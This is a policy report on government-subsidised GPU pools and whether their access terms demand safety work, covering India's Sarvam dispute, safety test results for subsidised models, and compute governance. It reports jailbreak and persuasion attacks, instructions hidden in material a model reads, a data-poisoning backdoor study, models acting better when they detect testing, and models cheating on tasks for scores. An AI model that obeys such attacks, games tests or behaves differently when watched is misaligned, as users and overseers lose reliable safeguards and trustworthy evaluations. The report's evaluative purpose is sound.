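South Korea waives its small charge for rented research GPUs when companies release their results as open source. For GPU time with a market price of ₩100 million, the waiver saves a company at most ₩7.5 million. That may persuade an undecided firm, but it is unlikely to persuade one with a valuable product.

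### Where the work happens

IndiaAI gives winning teams that are not yet companies 30 days to register as one. A consortium must become a single entity, which gives the ministry one party to contract with and, later, to own shares in. Developers must also train their models on data that represents India's languages and conditions.

Britain's conditions focus more on where the research takes place. Sovereign AI supports only start-ups that do serious AI research in the country. Users of Isambard-AI may send and receive data only from locations that the university or UKRI has approved. They may not use the machine for work classified above "official", the lowest British government security classification, and they must follow British and American export controls, which matter especially when someone logs in from abroad.

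The EU's definition of a European user is broad. Applicants from 44 countries and territories, including Britain, Israel, Tunisia and Türkiye, can use the EU's share of the supercomputers that EuroHPC acquired before 2020.

These rules mostly govern a company while it is applying for and using the GPUs. India's call does not prevent a developer from selling itself to a foreign buyer a year later. In Britain, the fund's right of first refusal may give it some warning of new investors. The British government can also block a takeover on security grounds under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but that act applies whether or not the company received subsidised GPU time.

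### Rules of conduct

Britain's *AI open access call* scored applications on four criteria, one of which covered "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" and how the applicant would manage them. Applicants scored one another, and they may have known a lot about a field such as materials science but little about the risks of AI. The call described no later check that winners keep to their plans. However, UKRI sends winners further terms with its offer letter, so individual awards may carry extra duties.

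According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, start-ups that receive its computing time undergo due diligence. The fund also expects them to obey all applicable laws, and names only copyright law specifically. Copyright law constrains a company that trains a model on text from the internet, but it protects authors and publishers more than the model's users.

The government can pause projects to free computing capacity for urgent national work, so it could pause a harmless project and leave a risky one running. UKRI has also withheld computing time for technical reasons. On its earlier Innovator route, applicants who had not already used a small Gateway award had to treat their first month as a trial. They received the full award only after showing that their plan was feasible and would work at a larger scale.

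The University of Bristol has the strongest powers over what happens on the machine. It can stop a running program to protect the system or other users, and end a user's access if the work poses a security risk "to the System or any third party". That could plausibly cover training a model to break into other people's computers. The university can also ask for information about a user's "Material" to check that the user is following the terms. The definition of Material includes computational results, and therefore a trained model.

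So the university could investigate a dangerous model and shut the project down. But users have no duty to look for dangerous capabilities, and the university may never learn that it has a reason to investigate. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* is stricter about extremist material, which researchers may handle only with written permission from an ethics committee. It contains no similar procedure for training a model that could help someone make a weapon.

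If a user's work harms someone who then sues, the user must cover the university's costs. This encourages a large institution to be careful, but a start-up with little money could not pay for serious damage anyway. In most other disputes, the university limits its own liability to £1,000.

### What the terms require on safety

Isambard-AI was built partly to support AI safety. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, which describes the project behind the machine, lists research that helps reduce "frontier risk", meaning risks from the most capable models. Users must make every reasonable effort to apply their results in line with that description. But the description also covers research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies in general, so a team can comply without doing any safety work.

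Schedule 1 also requires the university and its funder to identify ethical issues in "the Project" and take them to the relevant approval body. But the schedule defines the Project as building and running the supercomputer and managing access to it, and expressly excludes the users' own research.

The Access Terms also require users to obey the EU AI Act where it is relevant, along with any British AI law. Users who break these laws risk losing GPU time on top of any legal penalties. One clause also requires users to run AI "in accordance with any governmental guidance". Guidance is normally voluntary, but this clause makes it binding. The terms refer users to the Office for AI for details, but the government folded that office into its science department in 2024, so it is unclear which guidance users must follow.

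Under India's call, models should have "robust mechanisms for bias mitigation, fairness, and ethical AI principles". Applicants had to explain how they would protect privacy and ensure fairness, and promise to follow India's data protection and information technology laws, which already applied to them. Reviewers were supposed to judge these plans, although IndiaAI's webinar notice did not list ethics among the criteria. The call does not require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities, have outsiders evaluate it or report incidents after its release.

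India can enforce conditions because it pays in stages, and a developer that misses a milestone can lose its next payment. The call describes milestones as a way to track the model's progress, and reviewers looked for "aggressive but realistic" timelines. A company that stops for a month to fix a safety problem could therefore fall behind schedule with its funder.

The AI Factories' published list of duties does not mention safety, and the final report covers how the developer used its award. The European Commission has said that technology from the gigafactories will meet EU safety standards, which amounts to a promise that developers will follow existing law.

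NAIRR's goals of interpretability, security and trust help it choose which research to support, but they do not require a team working on crop disease to test its model for misuse. A researcher who uses credits from OpenAI or another donor must also accept that company's usage rules, like any other customer. So NAIRR users can face stricter rules from a company than from the government that runs the programme.

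It is easy to check whether recipients comply with South Korea's ban on commercial services and inference or Japan's limits on where developers may buy computing, but neither rule makes the resulting model safer.

California's AI law SB 53, passed in September 2025, sets up a group of experts to design CalCompute, a public GPU pool meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The group must recommend how to run the pool and how to choose users and projects, in a report due by 1 January 2027. This part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. CalCompute has no GPUs or users yet, so the group could propose conditions that apply from the start, whereas older pools would have to add them to existing contracts.

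SB 53 is better known for its rules on the largest AI developers, which apply regardless of who owns the GPUs. Like the rules in the EU and South Korea, they apply once training compute reaches a threshold. The table converts each threshold into GPU-hours, assuming 40 percent efficiency.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 69,000 |
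| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, safety duties | 10²⁶ | 69 million |
| California's SB 53, frontier models | 10²⁶ | 69 million |

Most awards provide far too little compute to train a model covered by the rules that require safety work. The EU's Fast Lane offers at most 50,000 GPU-hours, which is below the lowest threshold in the table. The largest award in Britain's open access call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, above which developers must test their models, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Training A.X K1 took about 2 percent of the compute needed to reach the Korean threshold. The EU also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

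Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly escape these duties too. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes much less, even when it removes the original model's safeguards.

| Scheme | Binding terms closest to safety | Stated purpose | Law that applies anyway |
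|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Follow government AI guidance; applicants to the open access call explain how they will manage ethical issues; the university can end access over security risks | Support AI safety research, among other work | UK law, export controls, and the EU AI Act where relevant |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | Submit a final report on the award | Help European companies and scientists develop AI | EU AI Act |
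| EU gigafactories | None on users so far, as no site exists | Technology that meets EU safety standards | EU AI Act |
| US NAIRR | Follow the donors' usage rules when spending their credits | Research on interpretability, security and trust, among other goals | Export controls and research-ethics rules |
| IndiaAI foundation models | Propose measures for fairness and privacy; meet milestones to get paid | Fair and ethical models for Indian needs | Data protection and information technology laws |
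| South Korea | No commercial services or inference on state GPUs | Technological sovereignty | AI Basic Act |
| Japan's GENIAC | Limits on where developers buy computing | A stronger domestic AI industry | AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties |
| CalCompute | None yet | "Safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI | SB 53's rules for frontier developers |

### The argument over Sarvam's Chinese models

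Sarvam opened Token Factory, its service for running open-weight models on machines in India, on 16 November 2026. Barik reports in *Why is Sarvam AI offering Chinese AI models* that the service offers models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, as well as Google's Gemma and Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model. Sarvam said it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day with one of the DeepSeek models.

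Critics found it strange that Sarvam, which had public support for reducing India's dependence on foreign AI, was selling foreign AI. Some worried that Indian businesses would come to rely on Chinese models before domestic alternatives were ready. Others were mainly disappointed, including Nischal Jain, co-founder of Egma AI, who wrote that people had expected Sarvam to be India's answer to the United States and China. Some also suspected that Sarvam was running the service on subsidised GPUs.

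Kumar denied this. He wrote that Sarvam had bought or rented the GPUs for Token Factory privately and had used its subsidised GPU hours to train its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch. He added that the subsidy for those hours had gone to the cloud companies that supplied the GPUs, not to Sarvam.

*Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026) reports that S. Krishnan of the IT ministry defended Sarvam on 25 November, saying that hosting open-weight models neither broke the mission's principles nor misused its incentives. He argued that AI companies need revenue and that Sarvam was still working on a trillion-parameter model. NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* adds that Sarvam had told the government about its plans and that several other start-ups had approached the government with similar ones. Krishnan said the government itself uses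 open-weight models because they keep data in the country.

Running a Chinese model on Indian machines keeps customers' data off Chinese companies' servers but does not change how the model behaves. Barik notes that local hosting leaves some security concerns unresolved. The public terms of India's call do not address these problems, because they cover only the model that a developer builds with state support, not the other models it sells.

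The government is right that Sarvam did nothing wrong under those terms. The call let developers make money, and Singh had said in 2025 that applicants could build their proposed models on existing open-source ones. A ban on selling other companies' models would probably have been a mistake, because revenue from Token Factory could help pay for Sarvam's next training run.

The government's evidence on the GPUs is weaker. Krishnan said he saw no misuse, but he was relying on "what Sarvam has told us" and on other people's experience. The ministry could check directly, because approved suppliers own the subsidised GPUs and have to bill for their use. Their billing records should show which machines Sarvam used and when, and publishing a summary could settle the question.

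Checking records cannot settle the argument about sovereignty, because people define the word differently. Some take it to mean owning a model that Indians trained, and others take it to mean controlling the machines and data, whoever made the model. The call did not specify which meaning applied, so critics held Sarvam to a promise that was not in its published terms. South Korea's ban on commercial services is easier to apply, since an official only has to find out whether a company served customers from a state GPU.

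India will soon need a more precise rule of its own. Krishnan said the government was working to extend its support for start-ups from training to inference, and that existing recipients would not have to apply again. If Sarvam receives subsidised GPUs for inference, it may no longer be able to say that Token Factory runs without public help, and taxpayers could pay part of the cost of serving DeepSeek's models. More than 200 companies have shown interest in the mission's next phase, and any of them could build a similar service.

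## How safe the models built on public pools are

Public contracts rarely require a safety test, so most evidence about these models' safety comes from tests that developers or outsiders chose to run. Those tests measure different things, such as whether a model will help with fraud, repeat stereotypes about caste or invent facts, and a model that does well on one can do badly on another.

### How a subsidy could change safety

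GPU subsidies bring in new developers, which tend to be small. A company with thirty engineers may have nobody whose main job is to attack its own model before release. It may also feel pressure to release quickly, both from India's milestone payments and from politicians. Sarvam announced its two largest models at a government AI summit, and a minister who has promised a national model by a certain date will not welcome a delay for more testing.

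Large private developers hurry too. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that companies had backed away from promises to release new systems only with adequate safety measures. A subsidised start-up could therefore take too little care and still be no worse than its competitors.

The IndiaAI Mission gives safety a low priority in its budget. Of its ₹103.7 billion, ₹205 million, or 0.2 percent, goes to "Safe & Trusted AI", according to the Financial Express. Compute gets 223 times as much. At the monthly price of an H100, the safety budget would buy about 1.5 million GPU-hours, less than a tenth of Sarvam's award.

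More GPU-hours would do little to fix this, because safety work on a finished model needs few of them. In safety training, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with good responses. For a 30-billion-parameter model, even 2 billion tokens of this training would take only about 250 H100-hours. Testing takes even less compute. Generating 1,000-token answers to 7,200 harmful prompts would probably use a few GPU-hours. The main expense is paying people to write realistic attacks in Tamil or Marathi and judge the answers. India helps its selected developers with other research costs, according to Rediff's *IndiaAI Mission Boosts National Autonomy With New Indigenous AI Models* (2026), so they could spend some of that money on testers.

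Public support can also make models safer, mainly by opening them to inspection. An early example is BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries built with subsidised time on a French supercomputer, Jean Zay. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) lists BLOOM's training dataset among the things the project made open. Outsiders can use open training data to check whether a model learned a false medical claim from a particular website, a check that commercial developers seldom allow.

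A public developer also has more reason than a commercial one to test a model in languages that bring in little revenue. A pool can give GPU-hours to independent researchers, who may find flaws in any developer's models.

### India's models

Sarvam trained its 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models on GPUs from the IndiaAI Mission. Its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes a sensible method of safety training. The company wrote rules for the models' behaviour, inspired by those of leading laboratories, and collected examples of common risks and risks specific to India. It also used automated attacks to find prompts that got past the models' safeguards, then trained the models on safe answers to those prompts.

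The company does not say how well this worked. Its benchmark tables compare the models with rivals on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and agentic tasks (those in which a model uses tools over many steps), but include no safety score.

An April 2026 test by the testing company Artificial Analysis gives some idea of how reliable Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B are. The models could answer each question or decline, and their score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B scored −72 (Artificial Analysis, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026). Both guessed far more often than similar models, which matters if a clinic or a bank uses them.

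The same tests suggest that the models are poor tools for a sophisticated attacker. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5 percent of a set of difficult command-line tasks, compared with 20.5 percent for GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model of about the same size.

Researchers have published more safety results for Sarvam-M, an older model with 24 billion parameters. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology tested it in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), which builds on testing software from the UK AI Security Institute. The ministry gave each model five prompts per task. Some were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Others concerned India's digital identity and payment systems, where a model should explain how to enrol but refuse to help forge a document.

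| Model | Refused harmful requests | Resisted jailbreaks | Handled identity and payment questions properly | Avoided stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

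Five prompts are far too few to rank models. A model that resists 60 percent of jailbreaks has about a one-in-three chance of resisting at least four out of five. The ministry calls the results preliminary and recommends at least 50 prompts per task. The ministry also has a financial interest in Sarvam, whose model had the highest average score across all the tasks. However, it has published the software so anyone can repeat the test.

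A larger study, *IndicSafeEval*, found much worse results. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 harmful questions in six persuasive styles, for example by citing an authority or claiming to be writing a play. They then translated these into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, which made 7,200 prompts. Sarvam-M gave a harmful answer about 70 percent of the time, as judged by another AI model.

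Other small open-weight models were about as vulnerable. When the prompt cited an authority, the attack worked 79 percent of the time on Sarvam-M, 76 percent on Google's Gemma 3 4B, 82 percent on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 74 percent on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Sarvam-M resisted 80 percent of jailbreaks in the ministry's study and about 30 percent in Mondal and colleagues' study. Chance could explain much of the gap because the ministry used only five prompts, and the two studies also used different attacks. Mondal and colleagues counted answers on topics such as financial advice and political lobbying as successful jailbreaks, though complying with those requests may do little harm. Their result is still more informative because their sample was larger.

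Neither study shows much about Sarvam's subsidised models. Sarvam made Sarvam-M by adapting Mistral Small, a French model, so it probably inherited some of that model's behaviour. The 30B and 105B models had different data and safety training.

Soket's founder, Abhishek Upperwal, said at the launch of EKA-1 that the company had put safeguards in place, including some against content on suicide and self-harm. Sharma reports no test results for them in *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models*. Safeguards against such content are important in a public chatbot, but Soket built EKA-1 to write code and carry out tasks for banks and cybersecurity teams, so a buyer would also want to know whether it will write malware or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

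ZenteiQ's two Dhīr models have 2 billion and 5 billion parameters and can run on a phone without an internet connection. Financial Express' *EKA-1, Dhir-2B and Dhir-5B* says their intended users include defence and sensitive government departments. Models this small are unlikely to teach an expert anything dangerous. Running them offline protects confidential files, but it also means that ZenteiQ cannot see when they give bad answers and that each user has to install any correction.

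Dangerous capabilities may become a bigger concern with BharatGen. By the usual rule of thumb, training Sarvam 105B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. BharatGen's award could supply more than 100 times that much compute, which would put its developers at a scale where EU law requires safety tests.

### Apertus and other European models

Switzerland has published much more. Apertus is a family of open models that the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on the centre's Alps supercomputer. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and took about 6 million GPU-hours to train. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives the percentage of attempts that drew a harmful answer on HarmBench, a set of requests for help with things like chemical weapons, cybercrime and harassment.

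The Swiss team ran the same test on other models, including several that European developers had trained on public supercomputers:

| Model | Computer | All requests | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Alps, Switzerland | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Salamandra 7B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 14.5 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
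| Minerva 7B | Leonardo, Italy | 33.9 | 23.8 | 35.9 |
| Teuken 7B | JUWELS, Germany | 45.3 | 53.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Private (Alibaba) | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Private (Meta) | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Private (Google) | 49.4 | 29.1 | 53.5 |

The team tested seven models trained on European public supercomputers, including smaller versions of Apertus and EuroLLM, and seven open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. On average, the public group gave harmful answers to 25 percent of requests and the private group to 30 percent. Scores vary so much within each group that chance could easily produce this difference. EuroLLM and Salamandra, both trained on MareNostrum 5, did well, while Teuken, trained on another public machine, did worse than most of the private models.

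Developers' choices probably affect a model's safety more than who owns the computer it was trained on. Apertus's team decided not to work on resistance to jailbreaks. It reasoned that anyone with an open model can undo its safety training, so whoever offers the model to the public should add guardrails, which are separate filters that check questions and answers. It also worried that too many refusals would make the model less useful. Apertus 70B accordingly refuses most harmful requests when they are made directly, but jailbreaks succeed more than a third of the time.

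The Apertus team did check by hand for some of the worst risks, including weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. It found room for improvement but nothing it thought justified delaying the release. It also set up a public system for reporting problems. An outside company, LatticeFlow, has tested Apertus too. Its *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption* reports that adding guardrails did not stop the model from answering normal questions.

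These scores are for the first version of Apertus. The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the new version can understand images and sound and is better at using tools. Each of these abilities gives an attacker another way to attack the model. For example, a model that reads web pages may follow instructions hidden in them.

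Apertus does well on openness. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), by the Dublin research lab AIAL, gives the summary for Apertus 1.5 a score of 87 out of 100 for transparency, but only 48 for the clarity of its general information. A good summary helps outsiders find out why a model misbehaves, though it does not make the model refuse harmful requests.

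### Weaker safeguards in less common languages

Most safety training uses English. A model may learn to refuse an English request for a phishing message but not the same request in Bengali, because it has seen few examples of refusals in Bengali. This matters for public pools because many governments fund models in order to have one that works in their own languages.

Recent evidence suggests that safeguards can be weaker in widely spoken languages than in rarer ones. In Mondal and colleagues' study, attacks on Sarvam-M worked best in Bengali and attacks on Llama worked best in Hindi, both of which have hundreds of millions of speakers. The gap between languages was widest in Llama-3-Nanda, which its developers trained mainly on Hindi and English. It gave harmful answers to 68 percent of prompts in Hindi, 26 percent in Bengali and 23 percent in Punjabi.

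Mondal and colleagues suspect that the model was simply bad at Punjabi. A confused or incoherent answer does not help a criminal, so the judge does not count it as harmful. If that is right, improving a model's Punjabi could also make it more dangerous in that language, unless the developer improves the safeguards at the same time. Sarvam and BharatGen are trying to improve their models' abilities in Indian languages.

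Apertus's safety scores differ little between languages. Its developers tested it in twelve languages on a benchmark that gives more weight to more serious harms, with lower scores being better. Averaged over the five types of harm, the 70-billion-parameter model scores 48.8 in English, 46.6 in Bengali and 48.9 in Thai. English has no advantage, perhaps because the team relied more on filtering the training data than on teaching the model to refuse. The scores may still be poor, since other open-weight models have scored roughly 21 to 45 on this benchmark, although the methods differ somewhat.

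Spelling can also matter, because many Indians type Hindi or Tamil in Latin letters and a model may have been trained on few refusals in that form. *IndicJR* (2026) uses about 45,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages to test native scripts, Latin letters and a mixture of both. Mondal and colleagues translated English prompts into formal Hindi, so their prompts do not cover Latin-letter or mixed spelling.

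A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examines this in Indian languages by telling some models that they are in a formal safety evaluation. A developer that uses only obvious test questions could overestimate how safe its model will be with real users.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Sarvam, Soket, ZenteiQ and the Swiss team have all published their models' weights (parameters). If one of these models has a dangerous flaw, its developer can publish a better version, but the old one stays on other people's computers, whereas a company that runs its model only as an online service can correct the flaw for every user within hours.

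*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026. Many of these are probably repeat downloads by the same users or automated systems, but even a tenth as many copies would be impossible to withdraw. Anyone who downloads the smaller version of Apertus 1.5 must accept a usage policy and share an email address (Swiss AI Initiative, *Apertus v1.5 8B*). The team could use those addresses to warn people about a flaw, but it cannot stop a user from passing the file to someone who never accepted the policy.

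One response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, since a user cannot extract facts it never learned. Apertus's developers partly took this approach, but the filters they mention remove personal data, toxic language and the work of authors who opted out, not information about weapons. A determined user could also train the model on the missing material.

Sarvam's and Apertus's weights seem to add little, if anything, to the risks that already exist in English. On Artificial Analysis' general capability index, Sarvam 105B scored 18 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can also download, scored 33. A criminal who could use either would choose the stronger model. Most open models also attract few users. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that 1 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, account for 99 percent of downloads.

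This argument is weaker for fraud and propaganda in languages that the big developers neglect, where public models are most useful and may also add the most risk. In Sarvam's own comparison, which used another AI model as the judge, its 105B model beat its rivals about 90 percent of the time across India's 22 official languages. Sarvam's model might therefore write a more convincing scam message in Odia than a stronger foreign model would. Apertus's developers had the same worry, so they tested by hand for propaganda in such languages.

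Open-weight models seem easier to manipulate than closed ones. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in material that models had to read. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against the best Google model and 94.3 percent of the time against an open-weight Nvidia model. This difference is not all due to open weights, since the companies that make the leading closed models can also spend more on security.

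A state can serve the public without publishing every part of a model. In the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Asian Development Bank officials warn that requiring developers to open every component, including data and weights, could make misuse easier. A state could fund a model, publish its data and test results, and offer it only as an online service. It could still correct mistakes, but a hospital could no longer run the model on its own machines, and users would again depend on somebody else's service.

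When a model's weights are open, it can be unclear who is responsible for its guardrails. The organisation Current AI has built a chatbot on Apertus, and Petersen stresses in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* that EPFL neither runs the chatbot nor manages its users' data. This division of work is reasonable if Current AI adds good guardrails, but a small company that downloads the same model may not know that it has to add its own.

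### Safety research on public machines

The grant document for Isambard-AI, published by the University of Bristol, made AI safety one of the machine's purposes. It lists the government's AI taskforce, which later became the UK AI Security Institute, among the public bodies the machine should serve. It does not reserve any GPU-hours for safety research.

The institute's study with Anthropic on corrupted training data shows why safety researchers need a large machine. The researchers wanted to know how many poisoned documents an attacker would have to put on the internet to plant a hidden fault in a model. To find out, they had to train many models from scratch with different numbers of poisoned documents. They found that about 250 were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Many people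 had assumed that an attacker would need proportionally more poisoned documents for larger models, which are trained on more text.

Training one 13-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 14,000 H100-hours. Few universities could pay for dozens of such runs, but 1 percent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity would cover more than 30 of them. The result is also useful to developers such as Soket and BharatGen, which train on large amounts of web text.

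NAIRR's GPU time and its donated credits support different kinds of safety research. A researcher can use OpenAI's credits to ask a model thousands of questions and record when it misbehaves. Studying what happens inside a model, or testing whether a new training method makes it safer, requires GPUs and a model whose weights are available.

It is hard to tell how much computing time goes to safety research. NAIRR's headline figures count projects, research teams and students rather than computing time. The Swiss AI Initiative allocated 8.5 million GPU-hours to large projects in its third call, more than it took to train the largest Apertus model, but that total does not list safety research separately. Safety research is also hard to distinguish from other work. For example, a team building a better Welsh speech model may spend a month reducing its errors, which is partly safety work.

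### Separating public compute from everything else

Even if Sarvam 105B proved much easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's latest model, that would not show that subsidised GPUs had made Sarvam careless, because the two models also differ in size, budget, age, language and the experience of their developers. A developer's wealth alone does not explain differences in model safety either. Gray Swan also measured how often models cheat on a task to get a good score, and the rate ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although both companies are very rich.

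The choice of test can affect scores more than the choice of model. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 16 percent of requests in the Swiss team's HarmBench results, but to more than 75 percent in most of the persuasive styles used by Mondal and colleagues. Comparing one model's score from the first study with another's from the second would therefore not show which model is safer.

South Korea's national model project is an imperfect test of public compute because SK Telecom trained its entry, A.X K1, on GPUs it procured itself. A safety test of that model would be better evidence about the national contest than about subsidised GPU-hours.

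UKRI's lottery among middle-ranked proposals could provide better evidence. Researchers could follow the winners and losers for two years, then run the same safety tests, in the same languages, on the models each group uses. The tests should include the losers' models even if they are foreign, because they show what developers use without the subsidy. A start-up without GPU-hours might adapt DeepSeek's model, which could be more or less safe than one it would have trained itself.

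Such a study would need nearly 40 models in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect, because HarmBench scores in the Swiss comparison typically differ from their group's average by about 15 points. Britain's cloud ballot is too small for that, and some of its winners will never release a model, so researchers would have to combine results from several rounds or countries.

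The average score would still not show how many models the subsidy adds. If public GPU-hours lead to 50 extra models that are about as safe as existing ones, the average does not change, but there are 50 more models for people to misuse. Some would have no users, while others might replace worse ones. To estimate the total harm, researchers would need to know how many people use each model and for what, which is hardest to find out for open-weight models that run offline.

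## How safety evaluation could be made a condition of access

A government that pays for a model's training can ask for safety tests in return, and can stop supplying GPU-hours if the developer refuses. It usually needs no new law for this, because developers sign a contract to get the hours.

### Why GPU-hours give a state leverage

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the case for governing AI through its hardware. Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. The owner can count the chips and decide who uses them, and a chip running one developer's job is unavailable to others. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control because people can copy them. The best time to impose a condition is therefore before or during training, while the developer still needs the chips.

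A data centre operator also records how much computing each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour. It can often tell training from inference, because a model that serves the public exchanges data with the internet all day, while a training job mostly reads files stored nearby.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that cloud companies use this knowledge on behalf of regulators. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines already do similar work when they check passengers' identities, as do banks when they look for money laundering.

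But Heim and colleagues also found that, although a provider can measure how much compute a job uses, it must see the customer's code and data to confirm that the customer ran a particular safety test. Few companies would let a commercial cloud provider see these, but a public pool can require it as a condition of using its GPUs.

The United States tried a version of this through regulation. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety results, and it required cloud companies to identify foreign customers. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A condition in a signed award would normally last until the award ended, though a new government could leave it out of later awards.

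Recent proposals would have companies account for all their computing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the leading developers report how much goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the log this would require, which would record each job's GPU-hours along with details such as the type of work, the user and the model. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic version, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. A public pool already has part of this log, since it has to track each project's hours.

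*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is sceptical of compute governance inside a country, because the United States has so far used it mainly to deny chips to its adversaries. This objection applies less to a public pool, which offers developers extra computing time. A company that dislikes the conditions can decline the GPU hours, although it may then have to compete with subsidised rivals.

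### Which awards the law misses

Legal thresholds cover only some of the models that developers can train on public pools. The EU's July 2026 amendments to its AI Act postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 or later. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million.

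The table shows which thresholds a developer could cross by spending its whole award on one model, at 40 percent efficiency.

| Award | GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | EU general-purpose guideline (10²³) | EU systemic risk (10²⁵) | California and South Korea (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, maximum | 50,000 | 7 × 10²² | Below | Below | Below |
| UK Sovereign AI, maximum | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
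| UK open access call, maximum | 1.4 million | 2 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| South Korea, 256 H200s for nine months | 1.7 million | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| Sarvam | 17.9 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Below |
| BharatGen, estimated range | 64 to 120 million | 0.9 to 1.7 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above | Uncertain |

South Korea's legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has little effect on projects in its own GPU pool, because a project that kept the maximum of 256 GPUs would need about 31 years to reach it. California applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes most companies that need a subsidy.

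A model can exceed a threshold in the table without the law applying to it. The EU's rules cover an Indian model only if its developer offers it in the EU. India has no compute threshold of its own, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes Britain's code for frontier AI as still emerging and without statutory force. The two largest awards in the table could therefore produce models that face no compute-based safety duties at home.

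Finished models also use much less compute than the awards allow, because developers spend many GPU hours on experiments. Training Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model took about 3 percent of the compute its award could supply, and that amount is well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

A pool's records could at least make the thresholds easier to enforce. Regulators often rely on companies' own reports, which Heim and colleagues consider unreliable when companies have reasons to hide things. The GPU-hours metered on a public machine put an upper limit on the computation a developer did there. For example, 2.7 million H100-hours cannot supply 10²⁵ FLOP in the number format developers usually use, even at perfect efficiency. The limit holds for a model only if the developer did no training elsewhere, so the contract should also require the developer to declare any private GPU-hours.

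### A condition in six stages

A safety evaluation condition could apply for the whole life of an award. The costs below are rough estimates and rise with project size.

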